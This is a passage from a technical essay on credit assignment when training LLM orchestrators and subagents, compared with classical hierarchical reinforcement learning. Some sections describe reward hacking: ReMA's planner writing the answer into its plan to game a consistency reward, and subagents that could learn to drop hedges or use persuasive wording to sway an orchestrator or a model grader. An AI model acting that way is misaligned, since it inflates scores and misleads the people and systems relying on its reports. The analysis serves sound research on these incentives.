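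An orchestrator can explain the purpose of a subtask in a sentence. For example, "Find the year this firm was founded; we are looking for the oldest of five firms, so don't confuse the founding with a later merger" identifies the mistake that would matter. A subagent that starts with a fresh context and a bare instruction lacks this information, like a worker in classical hierarchical reinforcement learning that can't see the overall goal. Training on an outcome reward can teach the subagent habits that work on average, but not what this particular task needs.

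### Classical systems that reward the outcome

It would be too simple to say that classical workers earn rewards for subgoals and subagents earn rewards for outcomes. Several classical designs also train the lower level on the result of the whole task. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) drops the separate reward for options. It adjusts both the option's policy and its termination condition to increase the expected return of the whole task. The value it assigns to arriving in a new state s′ while following option ω is

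U(ω, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, ω) + β V(s′)

where β is the probability that the option ends in s′. Q(s′, ω) is the expected return if the option continues, and V(s′) is the expected return if the upper level chooses again. The second term carries credit past the end of the option. An option that ends at door A receives the value of being 10 steps from the goal, and one that ends at door B receives the value of being 4 steps away. The algorithm thus learns the exit values that the MAXQ programmer had to supply by hand.

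The termination condition is trained on the same return. The update compares the value of the current option with the expected value of choosing a new one. An option worth more than the alternatives becomes less likely to end, as *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which adapts the method to language models, explains.

Under an outcome reward, the two levels stay distinct only while dividing the work improves the return, unless a designer adds something to preserve the division. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) notes that options trained only for return tend to disappear in the long run, because single actions are enough to solve any such task optimally. Harb and colleagues addressed this with a deliberation cost, a margin by which a new option must beat the current one before it takes over. A reward for reaching subgoals, by contrast,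 gives the lower level its own task from the start.

Other systems fall between these two. The worker in FeUdal Networks earns a weighted sum of both rewards. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzi, Alippi and Cini, 2025) keeps managers that send goals downward but does not measure whether the workers reach them. In the two-level version, a worker's reward is the manager's advantage for the goal it sent, divided by the number of steps the goal lasts. If the worker's external rewards over a five-step goal are 2 points better than the manager's value estimate predicted, each of its five actions earns 0.4.

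This technically preserves reward hiding, because the worker never receives the external reward directly, but the worker's reward still follows the outcome closely. Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising this reward also maximises the task's return if the other levels stay fixed while the worker learns, the discount factors are close to 1, and goals do not last too long. They adopted the scheme because the usual feudal approach requires a designer to invent a reward for each lower level, which can make training difficult.

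On this premise, language-model training differs most from the feudal design of 1993 and from later systems, such as HIRO, that reward workers only for reaching subgoals. Option-critic is a better precedent for jointly trained subagents, but it estimates a separate value for each action in each state, while the basic form of GRPO uses one number for the whole episode.

### One grade for every agent

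Suppose an orchestrator has to say which of two firms is older. Subagent A looks up the first firm, founded in 1987, and subagent B looks up the second, founded in 1995. The grader checks only the name of the older firm. Four attempts at the question might go like this:

| Episode | A reports | B reports | Final answer | Advantage under a broadcast reward | A's advantage under a reward for its own answer |
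|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1987 (right) | 1995 (right) | Right | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 1987 (right) | 1962 (wrong) | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 2004 (wrong) | 1995 (right) | Wrong | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 2004 (wrong) | 2010 (wrong) | Right by luck | +1 | −1 |

The outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO produces advantages of +1, −1, −1 and +1. Under a broadcast reward, every agent receives these same advantages, including A. One of A's two correct reports gets +1 and the other gets −1, and the same is true of its two incorrect reports. The advantages average zero for both kinds of report, so A gets no training signal from these four episodes about finding the right year. Rewarding A for its own answer would give advantages of +1 to both correct reports and −1 to both incorrect ones.

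The zero is correct, because A's accuracy made no difference to how often the final answer was right in these four episodes. More generally, suppose B is right with probability q, independently of A, and two wrong years always fall in the right order. The final answer is then right with probability q when A is right and 1 − q when A is wrong, so being right changes A's chance of a good grade by 2q − 1. That is a gain of 80 percentage points if B is right 90% of the time, but a loss of 40 points if B is right only 30% of the time. In the second case, training makes A's errors more likely.

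Luck matters much less in the five-company question because the grader checks every year. But a correct report from one subagent helps only if the other four are correct too. If each subagent is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the other four are all correct in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of episodes. At 50% accuracy, this falls to about 6%. A broadcast reward therefore gives each subagent the weakest signal when the subagents are least accurate and have the most to learn. Reward hiding avoids this problem for feudal workers.

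In *WIDESEEK-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to fill in large tables of facts from the web. The orchestrator can only delegate to subagents, which search and read pages in parallel, and all of them share one set of weights. The reward depends mainly on how well the finished table agrees with a reference. It is broadcast, so every token from every agent in an episode gets the same advantage. They chose this rule to keep training stable, and because they feared that more complex credit assignment would lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

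If every agent's text counted equally, an episode with an orchestrator and nine subagents would contribute five times as much to the training update as an episode with one subagent. Xu and colleagues report that orchestrators in such systems commonly start more and more subagents without improving the answer. They therefore divide each agent's contribution by the number of agents in its episode, so that extra subagents help only if they raise the final reward. As a side effect, the orchestrator's own text gets a tenth of the episode's weight when there are ten agents and half when there are two.

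On the WideSearch benchmark, the trained system had an item F1 score of 40.0%. This score measures how many individual entries are right and penalises missing ones. The same base model scored 31.2% in a multi-agent setup without this training, and DeepSeek-R1, which has well over a hundred times as many parameters, scored 41.3% as a single agent. A system trained with a broadcast reward can therefore improve substantially, although this one's overall success rate was only 0.4%. These scores don't show whether a separate reward for each subagent would have worked better. In the ablation by Gandhi and colleagues, which tests this more directly, a local reward beat a shared one, but the task was a game with exact checks.

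### Finer credit

Broadcast credit should become less informative as episodes get longer, which Zhang calls credit diffusion. When one final reward applies equally to many tokens, turns or agents, each one explains less of the reward's variation, and its contribution becomes hard to separate from noise in the baseline. Zhang presents this as an informal observation, without proving it or giving a rate. In a simple case where the final score is the average of n independent subagent results that vary equally, each result accounts for 1/n of the variance in the score, which is 20% with five subagents and 1% with a hundred.

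A single agent that writes a very long transcript has the same problem as a hierarchy. Zhang describes two responses: adding rewards closer to the individual decisions, or keeping the sparse final reward and working harder to divide up the credit. Zhang argues that these put the same effort in different places, so either can be competitive. In the survey's curated pool, 10 entries use shared rewards, 15 use hybrids and 4 reward agents individually, though Zhang cautions against reading these counts as shares of the whole field.

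M-GRPO adds a reward for the subagent's own work. *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (Hong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to train the orchestrator and subagent as separate models. The subagent's reward is a weighted sum of three parts: a reward for a valid format, the orchestrator's reward for a correct final answer, and a language model's assessment of how well the subagent did its subtask. A report in an invalid format earns nothing. Like FeUdal Networks, M-GRPO combines the outcome with a local measure, but in M-GRPO a language model provides the local measure.

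Suppose the mixture omits the format part and gives the other two parts a weight of one half each, and the judging model is always right. Over the four episodes, A earns 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.5, and B earns 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. M-GRPO subtracts the average reward of all the subagent runs, 0.5, from each run's reward and divides the result by their standard deviation, about 0.35. A's advantages are therefore +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. Its correct reports now average +0.71 and its incorrect ones −0.71. A judge that made mistakes would shrink that gap, and one that was wrong half the time would bring it back to zero.

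When all subagent runs are compared with each other, a subagent that happens to receive an easy subtask will tend to look better than average. Hong and colleagues also adjust every episode to the same number of subagent runs, eight in their set-up, by copying runs at random or dropping them. If the orchestrator called its subagent only once, that run counts eight times. Hong and colleagues report that M-GRPO consistently outperformed both a single agent trained with GRPO and a system with frozen subagents on three benchmarks of web research and general assistance. The comparison with frozen subagents suggests that training the subagent helped, but it doesn't show which part of the reward was responsible.

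SHARP takes Zhang's other route and tries to work out who contributed to the final result. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) bases it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that credits each member of a team with the average difference it makes when it joins each possible group of the others. Computing that for every group would take too long, so SHARP removes one subagent at a time from the finished episode and checks whether the final answer would still be right:

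credit of subagent m = outcome with m − outcome without m

SHARP makes the orchestrator's credit proportional to the average of its subagents' credits, counting negative ones as zero. It adds these credits to a broadcast reward and a reward for valid tool calls.

In episode 2, A reported the correct year, but the final answer was wrong. If the answer stays wrong without A's report, A's credit is 0, which is fairer than the −1 it would get under a broadcast reward. In episode 3, removing A's wrong year might let the orchestrator answer correctly, in which case A's credit would be −1. The result is less satisfactory in episode 4, where A earns +1 for reporting the wrong year if the lucky answer becomes wrong without its report. The method measures a subagent's effect on the grade, which doesn't always reflect whether the subagent did its job.

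Removing one subagent at a time also gives no credit for duplicated work. Suppose two subagents both find a year that the orchestrator needs, and either report would have been enough. Removing either one doesn't change the result, so both get 0, although the full Shapley value would give each subagent one half. An orchestrator that sends two subagents to check the same fact would get no credit for that precaution.

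SHARP, which uses Shapley credit, averaged 32.56 over four question-answering benchmarks, compared with 30.81 for MATPO, which gives all agents the same reward, and 27.89 for a single agent trained with GRPO. The lead over MATPO was 3.76 points on MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, but only 0.19 on FRAMES. SHARP also has an additional reward for tool calls, which may account for some of the difference. In an ablation on MuSiQue, accuracy was 47.00 without Shapley credit, 47.60 with credit for the orchestrator only, 48.00 with credit for the subagents only, and 50.76 with both. The two smaller gains could easily fall within the variation between training runs.

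*Who Deserves the Reward?* also reports that the share of subagents with negative credit, which it calls harmful, fell from 5.48% to 4.40%, while the share with positive credit rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. About 83% of subagents therefore still had zero credit after training. The paper interprets this as a sign that much of the delegation is redundant or neutral, though some of it may be useful checking that this measure can't detect.

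### What a subagent can learn beyond its subtask

An outcome reward reinforces any feature of a subagent's output that raises the final grade, even if the subagent's prompt doesn't include the overall question and its instruction didn't specify that feature. If reports with the feature precede good grades more often than reports without it, the update makes the feature more common.

Some of this is useful. A subagent might learn to mention that a firm changed its name, because the orchestrator makes fewer mistakes later when it has that information. This is equivalent to choosing door B, and a reward for the founding year alone would not encourage it.

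The same freedom lets training change how a subagent influences the orchestrator. Suppose the orchestrator ignores any report that contains the word "probably" and answers from memory. The subagent's uncertain reports are right 70% of the time, and the orchestrator's memory is right 40% of the time. A subagent that leaves out "probably" raises the success rate on those questions from 40% to 70%, so training reinforces the omission. But the reports now sound more certain than the evidence justifies, and the orchestrator can no longer tell when it should search again.

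A subagent can also influence the grader if the orchestrator copies its text into the final answer. Wording has little effect when a program compares that answer with a reference. But when a language model grades a long report without a reference, confident phrasing or an impressive list of sources could earn a better grade for the same facts. SHARP's credit would not remove this incentive, because persuasive text that changes the grade counts as a contribution to the outcome.

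If each subtask has its own reward, a subagent's score doesn't depend on what the orchestrator does with its report, so the subagent gains nothing by persuading the orchestrator. It can still gain by persuading whoever judges the subtask. M-GRPO's mixed reward leaves incentives to persuade both the orchestrator and the judge. Frozen subagents, such as those in Kimi K2.5, have neither incentive because no reward changes their behaviour.

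All of this is inferred from the objectives, not from observing trained subagents sway an orchestrator or a grader. Higher benchmark scores can't show whether it happens, since either more accurate or more persuasive reports could raise them. A developer could test for it by giving an orchestrator reports from trained and untrained subagents that contain the same wrong year, and counting how often it accepts the error from each group.

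*ReMA* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains pairs of language models to solve mathematics problems. The upper model writes a plan, and the lower model carries it out and gives the answer. They start as copies of one model, and the trainer updates each in turn while the other stays fixed. In the basic setting, both are rewarded for the correctness of the lower model's answer, with adjustments for format. With Qwen2.5-7B, the pair averaged 53.09 over seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.48 for ordinary single-agent training. On two benchmarks where a model judges other models' answers, the pair scored 70.22, slightly below the single agent's 71.15.

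Wan and colleagues then tried a different reward for the upper model, meant to encourage clear and detailed plans:

consistency reward = number of responses that give the most common answer / total number of responses

If six of eight responses to a plan give the answer 42, the upper model earns 0.75. It can earn the full reward by writing "the answer is 42" in the plan, as long as the lower model repeats it. Wan and colleagues found that the upper model often put the final answer in its plan. The lower model used a stock sentence about going through the solution step by step "to ensure clarity and correctness" 30 times as often as under the basic reward. Wan and colleagues call this a role reversal, in which the upper model solves the problem and the lower one checks the solution.

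The count only measures phrasing, and a model can write such a sentence without checking anything. The upper model's behaviour is stronger evidence for the general point, because it changed its message to the lower model in a way that raised its own reward and defeated the purpose of the plan. The setting still differs from a team of web-research subagents, because the lower model answers the whole problem instead of one part, the two models exchange only one plan and one response, and neither has more than 8 billion parameters.

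Roles can also disappear under the basic reward. In another experiment by Wan and colleagues, the upper model chose between splitting the problem, rewriting it, and passing it on without help. After about 20 training steps, a pair of models with 1 billion parameters always made the last choice. Wan and colleagues attribute this to penalties for badly formatted output, which that choice minimized. The result resembles the disappearance of options in option-critic, since the reward did not favor keeping a role that wasn't improving the outcome. A pair with 8 billion parameters kept using all three choices and learned to match them to the problem's difficulty.

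## What could the workers and subagents do before training?

In most classical systems, the worker starts with random weights, so at first it reaches its subgoals only by accident. If the manager sends it the coordinates of the north-east room, the worker moves much as it would if given any other pair of numbers. It learns to associate those numbers with the room during training, because it gets more reward when it happens to end up there.

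This also delays the manager's learning. Suppose the prize is in the north-east room, and an agent that gets inside finds it half the time. An untrained worker wanders into that room in 5% of attempts, whatever its orders. Every order, right or wrong, therefore leads to the prize 2.5% of the time, so the manager can't learn which order is right. Even if the manager gives the right order twenty times in a row, there is a 60% chance that the agent never finds the prize. Once the worker reaches the ordered room in 90% of attempts, the right order succeeds 45% of the time, and the chance of twenty failures in a row is below one in 100,000.

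The maze and the prize stayed the same throughout, but from the manager's side the worker is part of the environment. Leaving aside any reward collected on the way, the value to the manager of giving subgoal g in state s is

value of g in s = Σ p_k(s′ | s, g) × value of being in s′

where the sum runs over all states s′, and p_k is the probability that the worker, after k updates, ends up in s′. As k grows, p_k changes, and the manager's earlier experience becomes misleading. A manager that wrote off the north-east room early on has to try it again to discover its mistake. This problem is called non-stationarity, and HIRO's relabelling of old subgoals is one remedy for it.

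A subagent built on a pretrained language model can act on "Find the year this firm was founded" in the first training episode. Ruan and colleagues tested this indirectly on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. When subagents received only a bare instruction, the system answered 42 of the 50 correctly. It answered 46 when the orchestrator also passed on selected background. (These counts come from the results by difficulty level. The averages that Ruan and colleagues print, 86% and 96%, are slightly higher than those results imply.)

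However, a worker can understand an instruction and still fail to carry it out. *E3-ORCH* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) reports that a single agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved only 3.1% of GAIA questions, while one based on GPT-5-mini solved 29.1%. An orchestrator's early delegations can therefore fail too, but they fail more often when the request is hard or unclear. Better requests succeed more often from the start, so the orchestrator can learn from the difference in results.

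### What pretraining changes

The orchestrator and its subagents both learned the meaning of "founded" from similar text before this training. Unlike in the feudal maze, the reward doesn't have to establish a code between them. The orchestrator's first delegations are also sensible guesses, whereas an untrained manager's first orders are close to random.

Pretraining also makes it practical to freeze the lower level. If a designer froze a worker with random weights, the manager would have nothing useful to direct. With frozen subagents, p_k no longer depends on k, so training the orchestrator is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with one learner. Liu and colleagues explicitly treat their frozen subagents as part of the environment.

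A developer can replace the subagents after training, because a different model can read the same instructions. A worker that didn't train with a FeUdal manager can't interpret the directions that manager chooses. A new worker could more easily use HIRO's subgoals, which are positions, but it would still have to learn to walk. Ruan and colleagues ran two different subagent designs under one orchestrator on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The system solved 48.57% of tasks with the first design and 44.29% with the second. Working alone, the designs solved 28.57% and 34.29%, respectively.

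Because the skills already exist, the orchestrator only has to learn from the reward when to delegate, to whom, and in what form. A feudal manager chooses from a menu of valid orders, but an orchestrator can write an invalid plan, such as one in which two steps each wait for the other. Liu and colleagues give their orchestrator a small extra reward for plans that are well formed and run to completion. With that reward, 95.4% of the trained orchestrator's plans could run, compared with 60.4% without it.

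The last change is that a subagent starts with habits that no reward in the hierarchy selected. These habits come from pretraining and from its developer's later training, whereas a classical worker that starts from random weights acquires its habits from the rewards its designer set and from accidents of exploration that survive training. A subagent may answer the user's whole question when asked only for one year, decline a request that resembles a forbidden one, or prefer an encyclopedia to a company register. Liu and colleagues show each subagent the overall task "for context only" and end the prompt by forbidding it to attempt anything beyond its subtask.

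A frozen subagent has no incentive to exceed its instructions, but it may still do so out of habit. The orchestrator can only word its requests to reduce the harm from that habit, or send the work to another model.

### Pretrained skills in classical work

Some classical workers start with pretrained skills. Klissarov and colleagues count the reuse of skills among the main benefits of hierarchical reinforcement learning, and trace the idea back to 1994. For example, a designer can train a simulated robot to walk in several directions on open ground, freeze those skills, and train a new manager to choose among them in a maze. The manager then has a competent, unchanging lower level, much like an orchestrator with frozen subagents.

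Some methods find the skills without any task at all. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need" (2018), gives each skill a label z and rewards the agent for visiting states that reveal which skill is running:

reward = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here q is a classifier's estimate of the probability that state s came from skill z, and p is the probability of drawing that skill at random. With 50 equally likely skills, the reward is log 50, or about 3.9, when the state identifies the skill with certainty, and 0 when the state reveals nothing about it. The agent learns a set of distinguishable movements, such as running forwards or flipping over, that a manager can use later.

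These skills are much narrower than a language model's, and a typical collection has tens of them. The manager selects one with a label or a short vector, and has to discover by trial that label 17, for example, means running backwards. Five choices in a row from 50 skills give 312.5 million possible sequences, and the labels don't indicate which to try first. An orchestrator also has an enormous number of possible instructions to choose from, but its pretraining makes most of the useless ones unlikely.

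The skills also work only in situations similar to those in which the agent learned them. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a pretrained door-opening skill, which saves the agent from learning the motor control but may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle. The manager can then only choose the same skill again or choose another. If a subagent can't open a scanned annual report, however, an orchestrator can suggest looking for the same filing in a text format. A frozen subagent may still fail, because it may be unable to follow the suggestion.

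Klissarov and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, a robot that uses a language model to plan over named skills. The names help the planner choose, but the robot can still do only what is on its list. Classical work with frozen, pretrained skills is therefore the closest precedent on this premise. The remaining differences are how broad the skills are and how much the upper level knows about them before it starts.

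### How far a fixed pool limits the gain

With frozen subagents, training can't improve the system beyond what the best possible orchestrator could get out of them:

gain from training ≤ best score any orchestrator could reach with this pool − score before training

A small gain from training the orchestrator can mean that the subagents are weak, that the system was already using them well, or that training didn't work. Nobody can directly measure the best possible score with those subagents, but it is at least as high as the score a stronger orchestrator gets with them.

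Ruan and colleagues used Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator and Gemini-3-Flash, a much stronger model, for the subagents. Before training, the system correctly answered 56.97% of the 165 GAIA questions they used. They then trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 2,000 examples of Gemini-3-Flash acting as orchestrator, and the score rose to 68.48%. With Gemini-3-Flash as the orchestrator, the score was 80.00%. Training thus closed half the gap between the two orchestrators. The same subagents scored higher with the stronger orchestrator, so they did not limit the trained Qwen3-8B system to 68.48%.

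Part of the gain may come from trying more often, since the trained orchestrator made 56% more attempts and the average cost of a question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. A strong orchestrator may also add its own knowledge when it writes the final answer. The orchestrator was trained by imitation, so the experiment shows that it can learn to delegate to fixed subagents but leaves open whether reinforcement learning would achieve the same gain.

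The subagents mattered about as much as the orchestrator. With Gemini-3-Flash kept as the orchestrator, GAIA accuracy was 80.00% with Gemini-3-Flash subagents, 67.87% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 60.61% with Claude-4.5-haiku.

In *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration*, Dang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe Puppeteer, which uses reinforcement learning to train an orchestrator to pick which agent from a fixed pool acts next. Each agent combines a model, a pattern of reasoning such as criticising or summarising, and a set of tools. The orchestrator chooses among these agents but doesn't write instructions for them, which makes Puppeteer more like a classical manager with options than most language-model systems are.

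Dang and colleagues train it with REINFORCE, which adjusts the probability of every choice in an episode according to the episode's total reward. That reward is the quality of the final answer minus a cost for the computation used at each step. (Zhang describes Puppeteer as having a learned central critic, meaning a separate value estimate, but the update that Dang and colleagues give uses the episode's reward directly.) They compared scores early and late in training, averaged over four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, software writing and sentence writing:

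| Pool of agents | Early in training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large models, mixed | 0.689 | 0.773 | +0.084 |
| Small models, mixed | 0.627 | 0.632 | +0.005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B only | 0.507 | 0.615 | +0.108 |

A change of 0.005, with two benchmarks up and two down, is close to no change, although Dang and colleagues say that the small models followed a similar trend to the large ones. In the third row, a pool with only one small model gained the most. This doesn't fit the explanation, which the first two rows might suggest, that weak agents leave an orchestrator little to gain. That pool also had the lowest starting score, and after training it still scored below the mixed small pool before training. In this comparison, adding different small models to the pool raised the score more than training the orchestrator did.

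The reward also encouraged lower token use, which the scores don't measure. Token use fell during training in almost every setting. With large models, the orchestrator learned to stop earlier, while with small models it kept using about as many agents but chose ones that used fewer tokens. A pool that gained little in accuracy may still have become cheaper to run.

### Swapping the pool after training

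In *E3-ORCH*, Liu and colleagues tested the limits of the subagent pool more directly by training a Qwen2.5-7B orchestrator with GRPO on about 7,000 tasks while keeping the subagents frozen. The orchestrator sets an intermediate objective, splits it into subtasks, assigns each to a subagent, and uses the results to set the next objective. It sees the subagents only as anonymous entries like "model_a", with rankings of their capability and cost, so it can't rely on anything it has read about a named model.

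To judge a decision, the training program returns to the point in the episode where it was made, tries alternatives, and runs the rest of the task from each one. If k of the n continuations that follow a decision succeed, the performance reward is the probability that the decision's true success rate is higher than that of a hypothetical decision with no successes in n tries. One success in one try earns 0.83, two in four earn 0.92, and four in four earn 0.996, so a single lucky continuation counts for less than a longer record. These results are easier to interpret when the subagents are frozen, because the same assignment then has the same chance of success throughout training.

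During training, both entries in the pool were Qwen2.5-7B, with different context-length limits. At test time, Liu and colleagues changed the pool without retraining the orchestrator. The table gives scores on seven benchmarks, with a GPT-5-mini agent working alone for comparison. The first three benchmarks test mathematics, ALFWorld simulates household tasks in text, WebShop simulates shopping, and HLE is a set of difficult expert questions.

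| Benchmark | Two 7B subagents | One replaced by a 7B mathematics model | A 14B model added | GPT-5-mini subagents | GPT-5-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 35.0 | 35.2 | 37.2 | 73.2 | 54.2 |
| AIME25 | 31.5 | 32.8 | 33.5 | 63.8 | 45.1 |
| MATH500 | 90.4 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| ALFWorld | 70.2 | 71.0 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 87.1 |
| WebShop | 62.7 | 63.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 | 77.2 |
| GAIA | 20.5 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 29.1 |
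| HLE | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 26.2 | 16.8 |

On every benchmark, the trained orchestrator with two small subagents scored below GPT-5-mini working alone. Good delegation didn't make up for the weaker models. Subagent strength also mattered more than training method when Liu and colleagues tested six trained orchestration systems, including Puppeteer. On all seven benchmarks, the worst system with GPT-5-mini subagents beat the best system with 7B subagents.

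A weak pool doesn't always benefit less from orchestration, though. On GAIA, the full system beat a lone agent by 17.4 points when both used the 7B model and by 16.6 points when both used GPT-5-mini. On ALFWorld, the advantage was 39.0 points with the 7B model but only 8.0 with GPT-5-mini, which already scored close to perfect on its own. None of the comparisons includes the same orchestrator before training, so these differences combine the effects of the workflow and the training.

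Adding the 14B model raised scores by 1.7 to 3.1 points. In principle, a larger pool can't lower the best possible score, since an orchestrator can ignore the added model, but it can make the orchestrator's choices worse. MasRouter, a system that learns to assign models to roles, fell from 15.1 to 8.5 on GAIA with the larger pool. However, the configuration Liu and colleagues list also shortens the context limits of the two 7B subagents, so neither result isolates the effect of the added model.

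The results of adding the mathematics model are weaker evidence that the orchestrator can use a specialist. If the orchestrator had learned to send mathematical subtasks to the new subagent, the mathematics scores should have risen most. But the AIME24 mathematics score rose by only 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs, while the WebShop score rose by 1.1.

Results within the original pool are better evidence that the orchestrator learned to choose subagents. Over training, the share of calls that went to the cheaper subagent rose from 62% to 77% on GAIA but fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld. The orchestrator learned to favor different subagents for different kinds of task, while the subagents' abilities did not change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume accurate and stable profiles, so an orchestrator could choose badly if a subagent's ranking were wrong or out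 of date.

### Acquiring skills and choosing among them

Whether a classical finding applies to an orchestrator with frozen subagents depends partly on what improved during the experiment. In the feudal maze, much of the early delay and the later speed came from workers learning to get around. Frozen subagents don't learn, so that learning curve is a poor forecast for an orchestrator that uses them. Freezing also removes the problem that remedies for changing workers, such as HIRO's relabelling, were meant to address.

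Findings about choosing among existing skills are more useful. A fixed pool of subagents can have the same kind of gap as the hallway options of Sutton and colleagues, and training the orchestrator cannot fill it.

Jointly trained subagents are an intermediate case. Their behaviour changes during training, so the orchestrator's estimates can become outdated, but they already have some competence when training starts. If a subagent's success rate on some request rises from 70% to 80%, an old estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, whereas in the maze the worker's success rate rose from 5% to 90%, which made the early estimates almost useless. A classical result about non-stationarity may therefore describe the right kind of problem but greatly overstate its size.

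## Do the orchestrator and the subagents share weights?

In most classical hierarchies, the manager and the worker learn separate parameters. HIRO, for example, trains one neural network to choose subgoals and another to move the robot's joints. The two levels have little to share, because one sets a target every few steps and the other moves the joints at every step. In FeUdal Networks, both levels process the game screen through the same first layers, but after that each level has its own network.

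Reward hiding and training the levels in turn both depend on the orchestrator and subagents having separate weights. Wan and colleagues trained the levels in turn, using two copies of one model.

### Sharing among agents of the same kind

Parameter sharing has a longer history in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents usually work side by side and don't give each other orders. Ten robots with the same job can use one network, so each benefits from the experience of all ten. If their jobs differ, the designer can add a tag to each agent's observation. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a single policy can then match the best policy of every agent. If πᵢ is the best policy for agent i, the single policy reads the tag and does the same:

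π(a | o, i) = πᵢ(a | o)

for observation o and action a. A prompt that tells a language model whether it is the orchestrator or a subagent serves as such a tag. The proof shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training will find it.

Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, found that sharing one network and giving each agent an identifying tag often doesn't work well. In one test, each agent had to move to the landmark of its own colour. With 30 agents and five colours, separate networks reached a return of −398, while a shared network with tags reached only −948. In a smaller version of the test, widening the shared network as the number of colours grew did not solve the problem. Christianos and colleagues therefore suspect interference, in which an update that helps one agent damages what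 another has learned.

Sharing weights helped in Christianos and colleagues' simulated warehouse, where a robot earns a reward only when it delivers a shelf of the right colour. With 16 robots, separate networks reached 0.33 and a shared network with tags reached 21.30. They explain that sharing pools the rare rewards, so all the robots learn from one robot's success. The best result, 32.27, came from giving each group of similar robots its own network. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) also reports larger gains from sharing when rewards are sparser in two of its environments, although its average gains don't appear to be statistically significant. Grouping has a weakness, since agents that start out alike can take on different functions during training, as *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent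 RL* (2022) observes.

If these results applied to language models, they would favour one set of weights for the subagents and another for the orchestrator. But the classical agents had to learn everything from their own tasks, while an orchestrator and its subagents both depend on a pretrained ability to read, write and reason. They therefore have more to share than the classical agents did, and their updates may interfere with each other less.

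### One model in two roles

When one model plays both roles, each update adds two gradients on the same parameters θ:

new θ = θ + η (g_orch + g_sub)

Here η is the learning rate. Each role's gradient is a weighted sum, over the tokens that role wrote, of

advantage × ∇ log π_θ(token | context)

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (−1, 1) from the orchestrator's tokens and (2, 0) from the subagent's. If the two roles share weights, the update follows the sum, (1, 1), so the first parameter increases. With separate weights, the orchestrator's first parameter would have decreased.

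What a model learns as a subagent therefore affects it as an orchestrator. To a first approximation, the subagent's part of the update changes the probability of an orchestrator's output y in context c by

change in log π_θ(y | c) ≈ η ∇ log π_θ(y | c) · g_sub

A positive product makes the output more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. For example, if a subagent learns that company registers give better founding dates than encyclopedias, the orchestrator might start naming registers in its instructions, even if it has never been rewarded for doing so. But if subagents learn to send one-line reports, the orchestrator might also begin to write one-line instructions that leave out necessary background. If the product is close to zero, the roles barely affect each other. We can't predict the product's size from the formula alone.

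*EnvACE* (2026) uses an update of this kind for a model with an acting role and a rehearsing role. Both roles receive the reward of the whole episode, but the method compares each output only with others from the same role. Suppose one episode succeeds with one action and three rehearsals, and another fails with one of each. The average reward is 0.5 for actions and 0.75 for rehearsals, so before scaling, the action in the successful episode gets an advantage of +0.5 and each rehearsal in it gets +0.25. These separate baselines stop the more numerous rehearsals from distorting the actions' advantages. Both sets of advantages still update the same parameters, so the roles don't learn separately.

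Sharing weights weakens reward hiding. Suppose a developer rewards each subagent only for reporting a correct founding year, while a language model grades the orchestrator's final report. If confident wording earns better grades, the orchestrator's gradient makes such wording more likely. The subagents run on the same parameters, so their reports may become more confident too, even though the developer never applied the final grade to their tokens.

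In the feudal system, the worker's best policy doesn't depend on the reward for the whole task. When the orchestrator and subagent share weights, the subagent has no separate best policy, because training optimizes a single θ for the sum of both roles' rewards. This may produce a slightly worse subagent in return for a better orchestrator. Recursive Agent Optimization combines local rewards with shared weights, so the orchestrator's reward can still affect its subagents, which reward hiding prevented in the feudal system. This influence between roles could also be useful, for instance if rewarding subagents for accuracy made the orchestrator more accurate. The formula shows that one role's reward can affect the other role, but how much it does so in trained systems is conjecture.

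### How length determines influence

The size of each role's gradient depends partly on how the training program averages over tokens. Suppose three subagents write 4,000 tokens each, and the orchestrator then writes a 200-token synthesis. If the program averages within each output first and then across the four outputs, the synthesis gets a quarter of the total weight, and each of its tokens counts 20 times as much as a subagent's token. If the program averages over all 12,200 tokens at once, every token counts equally and the synthesis gets about 1.6% of the weight.

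An output's share of the gradient can differ greatly from its share of the weight. Gradients of individual tokens point in different directions and partly cancel out, and a longer output has more of them to cancel. If they all had the same size and independent directions, the length of their average over n tokens would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The synthesis would then supply about 72% of the combined gradient length under averaging within outputs, where it has a quarter of the weight, and about 11% under averaging over all tokens. These figures are only rough guides, because real token gradients are neither equal in size nor independent.

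A developer who shares weights has to decide how much each role should contribute to the gradient. Recursive Agent Optimization makes the total contribution of every level of its tree equal, and WideSeek-R1 divides each agent's contribution by the number of agents. With separate weights, this balance matters much less, because one role's gradient can't change another role's parameters.

### A comparison of shared and separate policies

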